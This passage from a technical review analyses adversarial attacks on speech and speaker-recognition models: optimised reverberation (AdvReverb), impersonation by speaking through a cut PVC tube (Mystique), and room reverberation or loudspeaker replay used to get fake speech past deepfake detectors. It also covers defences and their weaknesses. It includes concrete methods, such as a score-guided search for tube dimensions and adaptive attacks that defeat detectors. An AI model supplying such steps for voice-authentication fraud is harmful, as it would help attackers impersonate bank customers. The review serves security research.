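In the equation, the signal that AdvReverb adds consists of delayed and scaled copies of the speech. Unlike ordinary additive noise, it therefore contains only frequencies that the speech contains and dies away soon after the speech stops. This probably helps to explain AdvReverb's better scores on PESQ, a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording on a scale from about 1 to 4.6. AdvReverb scored 3.11 to 3.82 relative to reverberant speech, while the additive attacks scored 1.02 to 3.18 relative to dry speech.

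### What listeners noticed

The listening test is better evidence of stealth than these computed scores. The 30 volunteers heard the clips through earphones and from a loudspeaker half a metre away. Their equal error rate for AdvReverb was 37%, although the paper's introduction gives 33%. Both figures are closer to chance than the 28% for masked noise and the 6% to 7% for the other additive attacks.

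The researchers made this test harder for the listeners in one respect, by mixing AdvReverb's clips with innocent clips that had natural reverberation, whereas they had mixed the additive attacks with the original recordings. This is reasonable only if the victim expects to hear room reverberation.

AdvReverb's volunteers were also listening for noise, so they may have missed odd reverberation. García-Lázaro and Teng's listeners were right about 75% of the time when they focused on whether a room was real. Asking the same question about AdvReverb's clips would be a stricter test.

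### How much the tail matters

Chen and colleagues plotted optimised filters beside the response they had started from. The early reflections looked almost the same. Most of the differences were in the late reverberation, which the researchers concluded contributes most to the attack's success. This would help an attacker go unnoticed, since listeners in Traer and McDermott's experiments did not notice when random noise replaced the fine structure of a reverberation tail.

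The plots show where the filters changed, but they are weaker evidence of which changes fooled the model. If the tail starts at 50 milliseconds, it makes up three quarters of a 0.2-second filter. The penalty on the filter is the same for a given change at any point, so an optimiser would probably alter the tail a good deal even if all parts were equally useful. A direct test would be to restore the original tail in a successful filter and check whether the attack still works.

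Other experiments by the group are consistent with their explanation but do not prove it. Lengthening the filters from 0.05 to 0.30 seconds raised the success rate to nearly 100% and reduced the predicted sound quality. Longer filters include more of the reverberant tail, but they also have more values for the optimiser to adjust. Starting from rooms with weaker reverberation also tended to raise success and reduce quality.

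### Could a real room do this?

When a person sits still in an unchanging room, the same impulse response applies to everything they say. AdvReverb changes the response from one phoneme or group of phonemes to the next, often several times a second, so its output does not sound exactly like a still speaker in a real room.

Reverberation also changes as a speaker walks, somewhat as it does under AdvReverb. A person walking at one metre a second moves 16 centimetres during the g of "golden", which can turn a boost at some frequencies into a cut. However, a moving speaker's echoes change gradually and together, because they all depend on the same position. AdvReverb keeps its filters near the measured response, but its objective has no term that makes neighbouring filters change smoothly.

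The joins between segments may also be unrealistic. In a room, the echoes of one phoneme continue beneath the next, often for several tenths of a second. Chen and colleagues fade each segment out over its last 0.01 seconds, which may remove the echoes that should follow. The close match with ordinary reverberant speech suggests that any such error is small, at least for keywords and speaker identification.

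AdvReverb's output can therefore sound like reverberation, and may deceive people, even when no room could produce it. A program that estimated the room's acoustics separately from different parts of the recording might still find that the estimates disagreed, although it would have to allow for speakers who move.

### Files and real rooms

Chen and colleagues describe an attacker with a loudspeaker, but they report no success rate for audio captured by a microphone. Their "over-the-air samples" are files convolved with an impulse response, and they used a real loudspeaker only to play clips to the volunteers. The success rates of 95% to 99% were therefore measured on files. The basic objective also does not account for the acoustics of a second room.

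Theory gives some reason to expect a filter to survive that room better than added noise. The order of fixed filters does not matter:

x * r′ * h = (x * h) * r′

Playing the attack in a room with response h therefore has the same effect as applying the attack's filter to speech already recorded in that room. A filter that boosts 200 Hz by 2.9 decibels gives the same boost in the room, compared with the same speech played there without the attack. But the boost may affect the classifier's output differently once the room has altered the speech. The equation is only approximate when the filter changes with every phoneme, because the room's echoes carry sound from one segment into the next.

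An earlier attack did work in a real room. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, attacked a speaker-verification model, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. They divided speech into 64-millisecond frames and adjusted the strength of 128 frequency bands in each, like an equaliser whose settings change many times a second. This changes the timbre of the voice but adds no long tail of echoes, so it is a convolutional perturbation but not reverberation in the usual sense.

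The researchers optimised each filter over 8,000 steps, with a new combination of simulated reverberation, noise, delay and limited loudspeaker range at every step. In further simulations, the model accepted the altered speech as the target speaker 96.9% of the time. They then played 40 of the recordings from a small Bluetooth loudspeaker to a laptop in a room of 3.3 by 3.6 metres. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at 1 metre and 90% at 3.5 metres. An additive attack that had the same simulated distortions and kept its noise near the limits of hearing succeeded 92.5% of the time at 1 metre and 90% at 3.5 metres. The difference at 1 metre is only three of the 40 recordings.

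Filtering had a clearer advantage in how the audio sounded. Listeners recruited online compared both versions with the original and judged the filtered one closer in 65.9% of comparisons, even though filtering had changed the waveform more than three times as much by the L2 measure. Both attacks started from the same dry speech in this test, so neither was given an allowance for reverberation. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues' project page, *Audio adversarial examples with adaptive filtering*, gives one likely reason: the filter leaves silent passages silent, while the additive attack adds noise to them.

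These results make it plausible that AdvReverb could work over the air if its optimiser also averaged over rooms, but they do not show how well, because O'Reilly and colleagues attacked only speaker verification and used much shorter filters.

### Attacking without seeing inside the model

AdvReverb normally uses gradients from inside the model. For a black-box version, Chen and colleagues estimated them with a natural evolution strategy, which tries many small random changes and favours those that bring the output closer to the target:

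gradient ≈ (1 / mσ) Σᵢ F(x′ + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a burst of random noise, σ is its strength, and m is the number of bursts, which the researchers set to 50. F here has to be a numerical score, because most of these tiny changes would not alter the system's final label.

The estimate shows how to change the waveform, but the attacker can change only the filter. Each filter entry multiplies a delayed copy of the dry sound, so its gradient is the sum of the waveform gradient multiplied by that copy. (The formula printed in the paper uses the filter in place of the dry sound, which looks like a misprint.)

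With music as the carrier, the black-box version reached its target 93% of the time for keyword spotting, 100% for speaker identification and 73% for speech recognition. It needed 2,300 to 63,103 queries per recording, or roughly 46 to 1,260 steps of 50 queries each, and produced worse sound. An operator might well notice tens of thousands of similar requests, but an attacker with a private copy of the system could make them unseen.

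KENKU, an additive attack on speech recognition, had a success rate similar to AdvReverb's but needed only about ten queries, because it works on the acoustic features of the sound instead of probing the model. Its signal-to-noise ratio was also better in this comparison, but its PESQ score for sound quality was only 1.12. Reverberation can reduce audible damage in a black-box attack, but it requires far more queries.

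*Echo* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, September 2023) describes a fast, targeted black-box attack whose perturbation resembles reverberation and blends with the original voice. The attack accounts for distortions in the physical environment to make it more robust when played aloud. The researchers tested it on two audio systems with different room sizes, distances and background noise, and report that it worked both with audio files and over the air.

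The abstract of *Echo* gives no success rates or query counts, so it does not show how quickly the attack weakens with distance or noise. The paper cites evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and particle swarms, which can all search for a good solution without gradients, as well as the image-source method of simulating rooms. An attack could combine these by generating candidate rooms and keeping those that move the output towards the target, but the references are not enough to confirm that Echo works this way.

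### Removing what people cannot hear

*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), the filter that defeated masked noise in the listening tests, is designed to make attacks audible. It relies on the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. For each short frame and frequency band, the filter estimates the level below which a person would hear nothing. It then deletes every part of the sound that does not exceed this threshold by at least Φ decibels. Setting Φ to zero removes only what should be inaudible, while higher values also remove some audible sound. The full system also discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

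Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the Kaldi recogniser on filtered speech, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The word error rate on ordinary speech was 5.90% without the defence, 6.10% with Φ at zero and 7.83% with Φ at 14. Kaldi trained on unfiltered speech had a word error rate of 8.74% on filtered speech.

Some additive attacks by an adversary who knew about the filter still succeeded against the retrained system. All 50 attempts succeeded with Φ at 0, 27 at 9, two at 12 and none at 14. But the noise was on average 24 decibels louder than in attacks that hid their noise from listeners, or about 270 times the energy.

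Chen and colleagues tested the filter against AdvReverb. The attack's targeted success rate fell below 50%, then towards zero as they raised Φ. But the filter also left the systems of little use on normal input, with keyword accuracy falling below 20% and both the equal error rate for speaker recognition and the word error rate for speech recognition rising above 50%.

The researchers do not mention retraining their three models on filtered sound. A lack of retraining may explain part of the damage, though Kaldi performed fairly well without it at the mildest setting. The experiment therefore probably overstates the damage a properly installed Dompteur would do.

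Dompteur forces attackers to make audible changes, which AdvReverb already did. When the attacker included Dompteur's filter in the optimisation, AdvReverb succeeded more than 80% of the time even with Φ at 8. Listeners found this adaptive version easier to detect, with an equal error rate of 22% when Φ was 4. Masked noise adapted to the same defence was even easier to detect, with a rate of 7%.

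### Adding another room to expose the attack

Chen and colleagues had more success with a detector that Du, Pun and Zhang proposed in 2020. The detector convolves each recording with four random room responses, adds noise to the silent parts, and compares the model's output before and after these changes. The output should stay much the same for ordinary speech and vary more for an attack that depends on fine detail.

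The measure here is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| | Keyword spotting | Speaker identification | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, basic attack | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AUC, adaptive attack | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Targeted success, adaptive attack | 85% | 79% | 98% |

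The adaptive attacker included the same random rooms and noise in the optimisation and penalised changes in the output. This made the detector almost useless for speaker identification and weak for the other two tasks. The success rates do not measure how many recordings both produced the target output and escaped detection, which is what a defender would most want to know.

The first row of the table shows that adding simulated room reverberation changes the output enough for the detector to reveal the basic attack. Playing the attack over the air in a real room would probably disrupt it too. The adaptive version should be more robust, since its optimisation resembles the averaging over rooms that O'Reilly and colleagues used. An attacker who prepares for playback may therefore make this detector less effective without intending to.

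Simpler checks have worked against the basic attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Parveez, 2025), a research poster from Purdue University Fort Wayne, tested AdvReverb using 113 recordings. The attack succeeded on 96.2% of attempts against Wav2Vec2 and all attempts against Whisper. A detector that adds random noise to the input had an AUC of 1.0 for both models. Parveez did not report a test with an adaptive attacker, so the perfect score may be as fragile as those in the first row of the table.

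Parveez also tried two checks that use only the audio. The first measures high-frequency energy during pauses. It detected additive attacks well, with an AUC of 0.88 to 1.0, but did no better than chance on AdvReverb, as expected of a filter that adds little to silence. The second measures total low-frequency energy, and its AUC was 0.96 for AdvReverb and about 0.5 for the additive attacks. Because the benign recordings were clean, the second check may have detected little more than whether a recording was reverberant. If so, it would also reject honest users in echoing rooms. Testing it on naturally reverberant speech would show whether it does.

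The poster gives less support to the claim that AdvReverb sounds better. Against Wav2Vec2, AdvReverb's PESQ score was 1.86, between the scores of two additive attacks (1.64 and 2.07). However, AdvReverb did better for both models on a measure of distortion in the features that matter most to hearing.

### One filter for everything a person says

Other researchers have also used optimised filters to protect speakers. In *VoiceBlock*, from 2022, O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues trained a network to produce a changing filter as a person speaks, which avoids optimising a filter for each recording. The filter hid the speaker's identity, even from a recognition system not used in training.

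*ClearMask*, from 2025, uses optimised reverberation to protect recordings against voice cloning. It picks the measured response that most changes the voice's embedding, then adjusts that response to make the voice resemble a very different speaker's. To help the result transfer, it optimises against several voice encoders at once and stops when the loss for any of them no longer improves.

With this reverberation alone, a speaker-verification model rejected 83.5% to 95.0% of the clones made by three systems not used in the optimisation, compared with 4.2% to 11.3% without protection. The comparison does not include unoptimised reverberation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from optimisation.

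These filters last no more than 30 milliseconds, so they end before the late reverberation begins. At least some attacks on voice models therefore don't need a long reverberant tail. The goal was easier than AdvReverb's, though, because the cloned voice only had to sound like someone other than the speaker.

LiveMask, the version for live calls, also avoids the problem of a room that changes with every phoneme by learning one filter from 150 seconds of a person's speech and applying it to everything the person says afterwards. Reverberation alone still led the verification model to reject 83.5% to 93.6% of clones. Removing 16 fixed frequencies from the speech as well raised the figure to at least 99.7%.

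An adversary can estimate a fixed filter from many recordings, so it should be easier to remove than one that keeps changing. The researchers tested removal on the full ClearMask system, using estimated responses of various lengths, and the adversary never recovered a usable voice. But ClearMask had also deleted some frequencies and altered the style of the sound, and the adversary could not reverse either change. The test therefore does not show whether an optimised reverberation alone could withstand removal.

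## Speaking through a tube to be taken for someone else

AdvReverb's filters exist only in software, so the altered speech must reach a system as a file or through a loudspeaker. A person can also filter their voice with a physical object as they speak. In *Tubes Among Us* (2022), Shimaa Ahmed, Yash Wani and colleagues describe Mystique, an attack in which someone talks through a tube and a speaker-identification model misidentifies them as somebody else. The tubes were customised PVC pipes of a type that most hardware stores sell, according to *Down the tubes*, a news article from the researchers' university, the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

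Many defences assume that a live human voice is authentic, and the attack exploits this assumption. *MagLive* (2024), for example, describes a liveness detector that uses a phone's magnetometer to tell a person from a loudspeaker. Its threat model leaves out people who mimic a voice without machines, on the grounds that modern systems already resist them. An attacker speaking through a plastic tube is a live person using no magnet, so there is no loudspeaker for the detector to pick up.

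### A tube as a very small room

A voice begins as a buzz from the vocal folds. The buzz consists of a fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and its multiples. The throat and mouth strengthen some of these frequencies and weaken others. The strengthened regions, called formants, vary from vowel to vowel, and also from person to person because people's vocal tracts differ in length and shape. In their 2023 conference slides, Ahmed and colleagues treat the vocal tract as a chain of tubes, and a plastic tube held to the lips adds another tube to that chain.

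When sound reaches the far end of an open tube, part of it escapes and part reflects back inside. The reflected part returns to the near end, reflects again, and comes out of the far end one round trip late. Further round trips add weaker copies at the same interval. Suppose a round trip takes T seconds and leaves a share g of the amplitude. Apart from the initial delay, the tube's impulse response is then a series of clicks of height 1, g, g² and so on, spaced T seconds apart, and it multiplies the strength of a tone of frequency f by

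|R(f)| = 1 / |1 − g e^(−2πi · f · T)|

This is a linear filter, and convolution describes it as it does a room. If g is 0.5, tones that complete a whole number of cycles in each round trip come out at twice their original strength, and tones halfway between them come out at two thirds of their original strength.

Unlike a room, where reflections travel along paths of many different lengths, a narrow tube has in effect one path length, so all its reflections reinforce the same evenly spaced frequencies. High frequencies escape from the open end more easily than low ones, which leaves only a few strong peaks. The sound also dies away quickly. With g at 0.5, it falls by 6 decibels on each round trip and by 60 decibels after about ten, which takes less than 40 milliseconds in a tube 60 centimetres long.

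This reinforcement is called resonance. The lowest frequency at which an open tube resonates is

f₀ = c / (2(L + 0.8d))

where c is the speed of sound, L the tube's length and d its diameter. Half a wavelength of this tone fits into the tube. The term 0.8d is an end correction, needed because some of the air just outside each opening moves together with the air inside, so that the tube behaves as if it were slightly longer.

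A tube 61.3 centimetres long and 4 centimetres wide has an effective length of 0.613 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.645 metres. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second at 20 °C, so f₀ is 343/(2 × 0.645), or about 266 Hz. The next resonances are at about 532 and 798 Hz. The table in *Tubes Among Us* gives 270.7 Hz for this tube, which is less than 2% higher. Sound travels at roughly 349 metres a second at about 30 °C, which would account for the difference. Warm breath could therefore raise the resonance of a real tube by a similar amount, though the researchers may have used a slightly different constant.

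The tube's length affects its resonance much more than its width does. Cutting 10 centimetres off the tube raises f₀ from 266 to 315 Hz. Widening it from 4 to 6 centimetres lowers f₀ by only about 6 Hz, and shortening the wider tube by 1.6 centimetres restores the original resonance. The two tubes would still sound different, because a wider opening lets more sound escape, which makes the peaks lower and broader.

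### Searching for a useful tube

Cutting and testing hundreds of pipes would be slow, so Ahmed and colleagues predict the effect of each tube with a filter that has peaks at its resonances. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Record the attacker speaking normally.
2. Choose a length and a diameter, compute the filter for that tube and apply it to the recording.
3. Submit the filtered recording to the speaker-identification model and read the scores it returns.
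4. Use the scores to choose better dimensions, and repeat.
5. Cut a real tube to the dimensions that worked, and speak through it.

This black-box search is far smaller than AdvReverb's, because the attacker adjusts only two numbers instead of thousands.

Searching over only the tube's length and diameter is easy, but it limits whom the attacker can impersonate. As these two numbers vary, the embedding of the filtered voice moves over a two-dimensional surface in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. The attacker can impersonate only people whose region of the space this surface crosses. An attacker with a different voice has a different surface, and so a different set of possible victims.

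The search also requires scores, which a careful operator would not reveal. But *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on a purely digital impersonation attack, points out that back-end services frequently send scores to the client even when the user sees only "accept" or "reject". If verification runs on the attacker's own device, the attacker may control the whole process. An attacker with no access to scores would have to develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target.

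### Some identities, but not any identity

In simulation, a speaker using a tube could be taken for an average of 500 of the 7,205 identities in one model (about 7%) and 137 of the 250 in another (55%). The difference may be partly due to the number of identities. A model that divides all voices among 250 people probably gives each person a larger region of the embedding space, which is easier to hit.

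An attacker who wanted to impersonate one particular person in the larger model would usually fail, because on average no tube worked for about 93 targets in 100. If ten attackers could each impersonate a random 7% of the identities, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them could impersonate a given target would be about half. The real chance is likely to be lower, because some identities are probably easy for every attacker to impersonate and others hard.

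The filter correctly predicted the real tube's outcome in only 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the test. An attacker could therefore use it to draw up a list of candidates, but could not rely on any single prediction.

The most direct evidence comes from 14 people who spoke through tubes. Of the impersonations that the filter had predicted would work, 61.6% worked live. When people tried to sound like the target without a tube, they succeeded 6.2% of the time.

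The 61.6% applies only to targets already on the filter's list. The chance of success against a person chosen at random is that rate multiplied by the share of identities within reach. If the live rate held, this would be about 4% for the larger model and 34% for the smaller one. An attacker who would accept any of several accounts has much better odds. If the attacker tried three predicted identities and the attempts were independent, at least one would work about 94% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a speaker whose voice the filter models badly may fail with all three.

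### Would it be enough to choose a similar victim?

The comparison with unaided imitation somewhat favours the tube, because the filter had selected targets that suited a tube. A sensible imitator would also select targets, choosing people who already sounded similar. *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019) tested this strategy with six untrained Finnish speakers. The researchers used a public speaker-verification system to find each speaker's closest match among 7,365 celebrities, along with less similar targets for comparison. The volunteers listened to the targets and practised. The researchers then scored the mimicry with a different verification system, which gave the volunteers no feedback.

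Choosing a target with a similar voice mattered more than mimicking the target. The similarity scores transferred well from the first system to the second, but trying to imitate the target did not generally bring the scores any closer. The volunteers changed their speaking rate considerably but their pitch and formants only modestly.

That result helps explain why a tube might succeed where imitation fails. Untrained people can easily talk faster or slower, but they have little control over the resonances of their vocal tracts, which a tube changes for them. Trained speakers have more options, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) lists pitch, articulation, resonance and accent among the features that people can alter deliberately. It cites this as one reason not to treat a voice as fixed like a fingerprint.

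*Tubes Among Us* and the mimicry study used different models and speakers, so their results do not show how much a tube adds once the attacker has chosen the most similar victim. A fair test would give both methods the same freedom to choose a victim. Each attacker would speak to the model in their natural voice, posing as the closest match, and then through a tube, posing as the filter's best candidate.

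### Does a shift in pitch explain the attack?

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the tube shifts the pitch of the attacker's voice, which makes the model confuse the attacker with someone else. They tested whether the tube's size predicted the size of the shift and found that its dimensions accounted for 55% of the variation in pitch shift (R-squared = 0.55).

This supports only the first step of the explanation, that the tube changes the pitch. The test did not measure whether larger pitch shifts caused more misidentifications, or whether the model misidentified speakers as people whose pitch matched the altered voice.

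Even the first step is puzzling, because a tube, like a room, cannot move a tone to a different frequency. Take a voice with a pitch of 120 Hz and the tube that resonates at 266 Hz, again with g at 0.5:

| Component of the voice | 120 Hz | 240 Hz | 360 Hz | 480 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength after the tube, relative to before | 0.67 | 1.52 | 0.73 | 1.05 |

The components are still 120 Hz apart, so the vocal folds' frequency has not changed. But the component at 240 Hz has risen about 7 decibels relative to the one at 120 Hz, and a program that estimates pitch might now report 240 Hz. A measured pitch shift could therefore be a side effect of this change in relative strength.

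In a live test, the speaker's pitch may also actually change. The tube sends some sound back towards the speaker's mouth and alters how speakers hear themselves, and either effect could lead them to speak differently. A filter applied to an existing recording would not capture such changes, which may be one reason the filter and the real tube gave different results so often.

The simulated results are the strongest evidence that pitch is not the whole explanation. The filter did not change the frequency of the vocal folds, yet it made it possible to impersonate hundreds of identities. Changing the relative strengths of frequencies must therefore be enough to mislead these models, at least in simulation. A tube's resonant peaks resemble additional formants, and the models may respond to those peaks directly.

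A later device supports the view that resonance alone can disrupt speaker recognition. *Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoMask, a set of small 3D-printed resonators that fits around a microphone and protects the speaker's identity. The resonators disturb the sound between about 300 and 700 Hz. The researchers chose this band because it is near the first formant, which carries much of the information about identity. The second resonance of the 61.3-centimetre tube, at 532 Hz, falls in the same band.

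With EchoMask in place, more than 90% of attempts to match a voice to the same person's unaltered recording failed, while a speech recogniser still transcribed over 95% of the words correctly. EchoMask's effect depended on the direction of the sound. Without the three-unit layout that covers different angles, the failure rate fell to about 30% for a speaker at 90 degrees to the microphone. Mystique's attacker avoids this problem by speaking straight into the tube.

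EchoMask had an easier task, however, because it only had to stop the system from recognising the speaker, whereas Mystique has to make the system recognise a particular other person. The experiment also did not separate measured pitch from the other effects of resonance. Researchers could separate them by changing a recording's pitch without adding peaks, adding peaks without changing the pitch, and comparing the identities a model returned.

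### What listeners heard

The tube fooled models more easily than people. Most listeners in Ahmed and colleagues' study were not fooled by the impersonations, and 63% of the samples sounded unnatural to them. This is unsurprising, because a tube doesn't change the attacker's accent, rhythm or emphasis, and it gives speech a recognisable hollow sound.

How much the odd voice matters depends on who is listening. An automated telephone line may have no human listener, in which case the voice does not hinder the attacker. A bank employee on the call might become suspicious, but would have to distinguish the tube from a poor connection or a cheap headset. Mystique is thus less stealthy than AdvReverb was designed to be, but it does not need a loudspeaker.

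### Detectors trained on tubes

Ahmed and colleagues also tested spoofing detectors, which failed to stop the attack. The speech came from a live person, so it contained no trace of a speech synthesiser or a loudspeaker for them to detect. Vestman and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that effective mimicry would be hard to counter because natural speech lacks the processing artefacts that reveal technical attacks.

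Training the detectors on recordings of people speaking through tubes improved their performance, but some lost much of that improvement when they were tested on tubes that had not appeared in the training data.

The tube formula suggests a reason. A detector trained on the 61.3-centimetre tube could do well by looking for peaks near 266, 532 and 798 Hz. A 50-centimetre tube of the same width has its peaks at about 322, 645 and 967 Hz, so a detector that relied on the original frequencies would miss it. Both tubes produce evenly spaced peaks. The detectors that kept more of their gain may have learned something closer to this general pattern, though the test did not establish what they had learned.

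The loss matters because an attacker can easily cut a tube to a different length. A detector has to recognise tubes in general while still accepting honest customers whose voices pass through something similar, such as a motorcycle helmet or a cupped hand. Measuring its errors on such speech would show whether it detects attacks or merely unusual resonances.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their findings extend to liveness detection and cast doubt on voice identification in settings such as phone banking. There is a strong case against relying on liveness detection alone, since a live speaker passes it by definition. The risk to a particular bank is harder to judge, because it depends on how many customers an attacker can reach, whether the system returns scores, how many failed attempts it allows and whether it requires anything besides a voice.

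### Newer speaker models

No later study appears to have repeated the tube attack on speaker models released since. EchoMask comes closest, but Ning and colleagues tested it mostly on older systems: the neural networks ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, two statistical systems that predate them, and a commercial service from the Chinese company iFlytek. The iFlytek result shows only that resonance can keep a deployed product from identifying the speaker.

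*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) compared several models, including newer ones, under noise, reverberation, compression and digital attacks, but did not test tubes. FakeBob, a black-box attack that adds a computed signal to a recording, produced equal error rates of 62.4% for ECAPA-TDNN (worse than guessing), 35.5% for MFA-Conformer and 10.8% for the newer ReDimNet. Under a white-box attack that follows the model's gradient, the gap between ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet was smaller, with rates of 52.6% and 37.6%.

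These figures are weak evidence that ReDimNet would resist a tube better than ECAPA-TDNN. Added signals exploit fine details of a model's response, whereas a tube changes the strength of whole regions of the spectrum, so a model that resists added signals may not resist a tube.

Tests that change the recording conditions are somewhat closer to speaking through a tube. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that ECAPA-TDNN, TitaNet, ECAPA2 and ReDimNet all performed worse when the acoustic conditions differed from those in training. *OpenSVBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 18 public models, including ReDimNet2, and 11 groups of scenarios, such as distance and recording device.

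*Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025) is the nearest comparison, because it convolved speech with room impulse responses, which filter a voice linearly as a tube does. ECAPA-TDNN still performed well with reverberation times below one second, while the large version of TitaNet failed dramatically above 0.25 seconds. But Mystique searches for the particular filter that produces a wrong identity, so a model that performs well on average in ordinary rooms could still be vulnerable. An easy first test would be to apply the tube filter to recordings and run them through the public models. The result would still have to be confirmed with live speakers, because the filter and the real tube often gave different results.

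## Fake speech made to pass as real with simulated rooms and real replays

A fraudster who has cloned a voice can disguise the fake recording by convolving it with the impulse response of an ordinary room, or by playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Neither method requires a tube, an optimised filter or access to the detector, and anyone with two phones can re-record a file. The goal is also easier than AdvReverb's or Mystique's, because a fake-speech detector has only two possible outputs and the attacker just needs it to output "real".

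### Reverberation added only to the fakes

Luong and colleagues added simulated room reverberation to fake speech and tested three public detectors on it. The training data came from ASVspoof 2019, part of a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. One detector, RawNet2, works directly on the waveform. The other two start from wav2vec 2.0, a large network trained on unlabelled speech recordings, and pass its output to a second network, AASIST in one detector and a Conformer in the other.

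The researchers took measured impulse responses from Traer and McDermott's survey, left out the most extreme, and kept 30 for testing. They convolved fake clips from ASVspoof 2021 with these responses and left the real clips unchanged. The equal error rate rose from 2.34% to 4.00% for the AASIST detector, from 2.78% to 5.90% for the Conformer, and from 26.38% to 39.53% for RawNet2, which was already a poor detector.

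The higher EERs are calculated at new, stricter thresholds, so an operator who kept the Conformer's original threshold would accept more than 5.90% of the reverberant fakes.

A larger test used 15,000 synthetic room responses, with T60 values from 0.02 to 2 seconds and direct-to-reverberant ratios (DRR) from −10 to 30 decibels. RawNet2 accepted many more fakes as the DRR fell, so fakes that sounded farther away were more likely to pass. The Conformer's errors varied little with either quantity. The AASIST detector showed no clear trend, but it performed unusually poorly at particular combinations of T60 and DRR. An attacker could look for such combinations by trying many settings. Proteus, a later system, automates a search through everyday audio effects.

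Luong and colleagues also argue that reverberation helps deceive people because it masks imperfections in synthetic speech. They put examples online but did not run a listening test.

### Altering one class or both

Altering only the fakes is a sensible way to estimate how many would pass as real, since an attacker cannot control the recordings that honest people send. But it does not show why they pass. The detector may have learned to treat reverberation as a sign of a real recording, or the reverberation may hide traces left by the speech synthesiser.

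Adding reverberation to the real clips too would help to separate these explanations. If the detector treats reverberation as a sign of real speech, all the scores should rise together. The EER would then stay about the same, although the operator would have to move the threshold. If reverberation instead hides the synthesiser's traces, the two classes should become harder to tell apart and the EER should rise.

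A test that alters only the fakes can also overstate how well a defence works. A detector that labelled every reverberant recording as fake would catch all the reverberant fakes, but the results would not show that it also rejected genuine customers calling from reverberant rooms such as kitchens.

Adding noise only to fake speech can improve a detector's score even when adding it to both real and fake speech worsens it, as Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) found in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They measured a detection cost, which combines missed fakes with rejected real speech at a fixed threshold. For one detector, the cost was 0.26 on unaltered speech. Loud white noise reduced it to about 0.20 when added only to the fakes, but raised it to about 1.65 when added to both classes, evidently because the noise made real speech look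 fake. They did not run this comparison with reverberation, and Luong and colleagues' results do not show whether reverberation would have the same effect.

### Training on reverberant speech

Luong and colleagues then retrained the detectors, adding reverberation to 99% of the training clips. Nearly all the clips, real and fake, were now reverberant, so the detectors could not use reverberation to tell them apart.

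They compared three sources of room responses. One was the 234 recorded responses left over from the test. Another was a set of 117,000 synthetic responses, made by altering each recorded one 500 times. A change in DRR requires scaling the direct sound relative to everything after it. To change the reverberation time from T to T′, one can multiply the tail, t seconds after the direct sound, by

10^(−3t(1/T′ − 1/T))

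For example, lengthening the T60 from 0.5 to 1 second makes the tail 30 decibels stronger at half a second, because by then it has fallen by 30 decibels instead of 60. The synthetic set therefore consists of new versions of the same 234 responses and adds no new rooms. The last source was a public collection of 60,000 responses simulated with the image-source method.

The table gives the EER on dry fakes, followed by the EER on fakes convolved with the 30 recorded test responses.

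| Responses used in training | AASIST | Conformer | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34% → 4.00% | 2.78% → 5.90% | 26.38% → 39.53% |
| 234 recorded | 3.46% → 8.30% | 2.68% → 4.00% | 26.31% → 30.62% |
| 117,000 synthetic | 1.72% → 2.53% | 2.34% → 4.67% | 28.63% → 29.07% |
| 60,000 simulated | 4.07% → 4.07% | 2.51% → 4.60% | 28.03% → 31.48% |

The AASIST detector trained on synthetic responses had the lowest EER on reverberant fakes, 2.53%. Its EER also fell on speech without added reverberation, from 2.85% to 2.13% across the full ASVspoof 2021 test, which includes eight kinds of compression.

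Training on the 234 recorded responses made the same architecture worse, with an EER of 8.30% on reverberant fakes. Luong and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to this small collection. A version saved after 17 passes through the training data instead of 47 had a lower EER of 6.13%, which is consistent with overfitting, but this was still higher than the EER without any reverberation training.

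However, a small collection did not harm the other detectors. The Conformer did better with the 234 recorded responses than with the 117,000 synthetic ones, and RawNet2 improved with both. The number of responses may matter, but these results do not show how many a defender generally needs.

Another problem with judging a defence by how much an attack changes its error rate is that a detector can be unaffected by the attack and still have a higher error rate than before. After training on the simulated rooms, the AASIST detector had an EER of 4.07% both with and without reverberation. This was slightly worse than the original detector on reverberant fakes and much worse on dry ones.

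### Playing fakes through real loudspeakers

In a larger experiment, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) used physical playback instead of simulated rooms. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, they played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Their dataset, ReplayDF, covers 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, six languages and four speech generators. Each combination contributes 240 real and 240 fake clips, for a total of 52,320 recordings, or 132.5 hours.

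All six public detectors the researchers tested did worse on the re-recorded speech. The best, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an equal error rate (EER) of 10.6% on the original files and 24.8% after replay. They then trained this architecture on five other datasets. The EER of the strongest version, trained on ODSS, rose from 4.7% to 18.2% after replay.

Because Müller and colleagues re-recorded both classes, they could see which one caused the errors. The table gives the percentage of clips that the ODSS-trained detector labelled correctly, before and after retraining with room responses.

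| Source of speech | Original files | Original files, retrained | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
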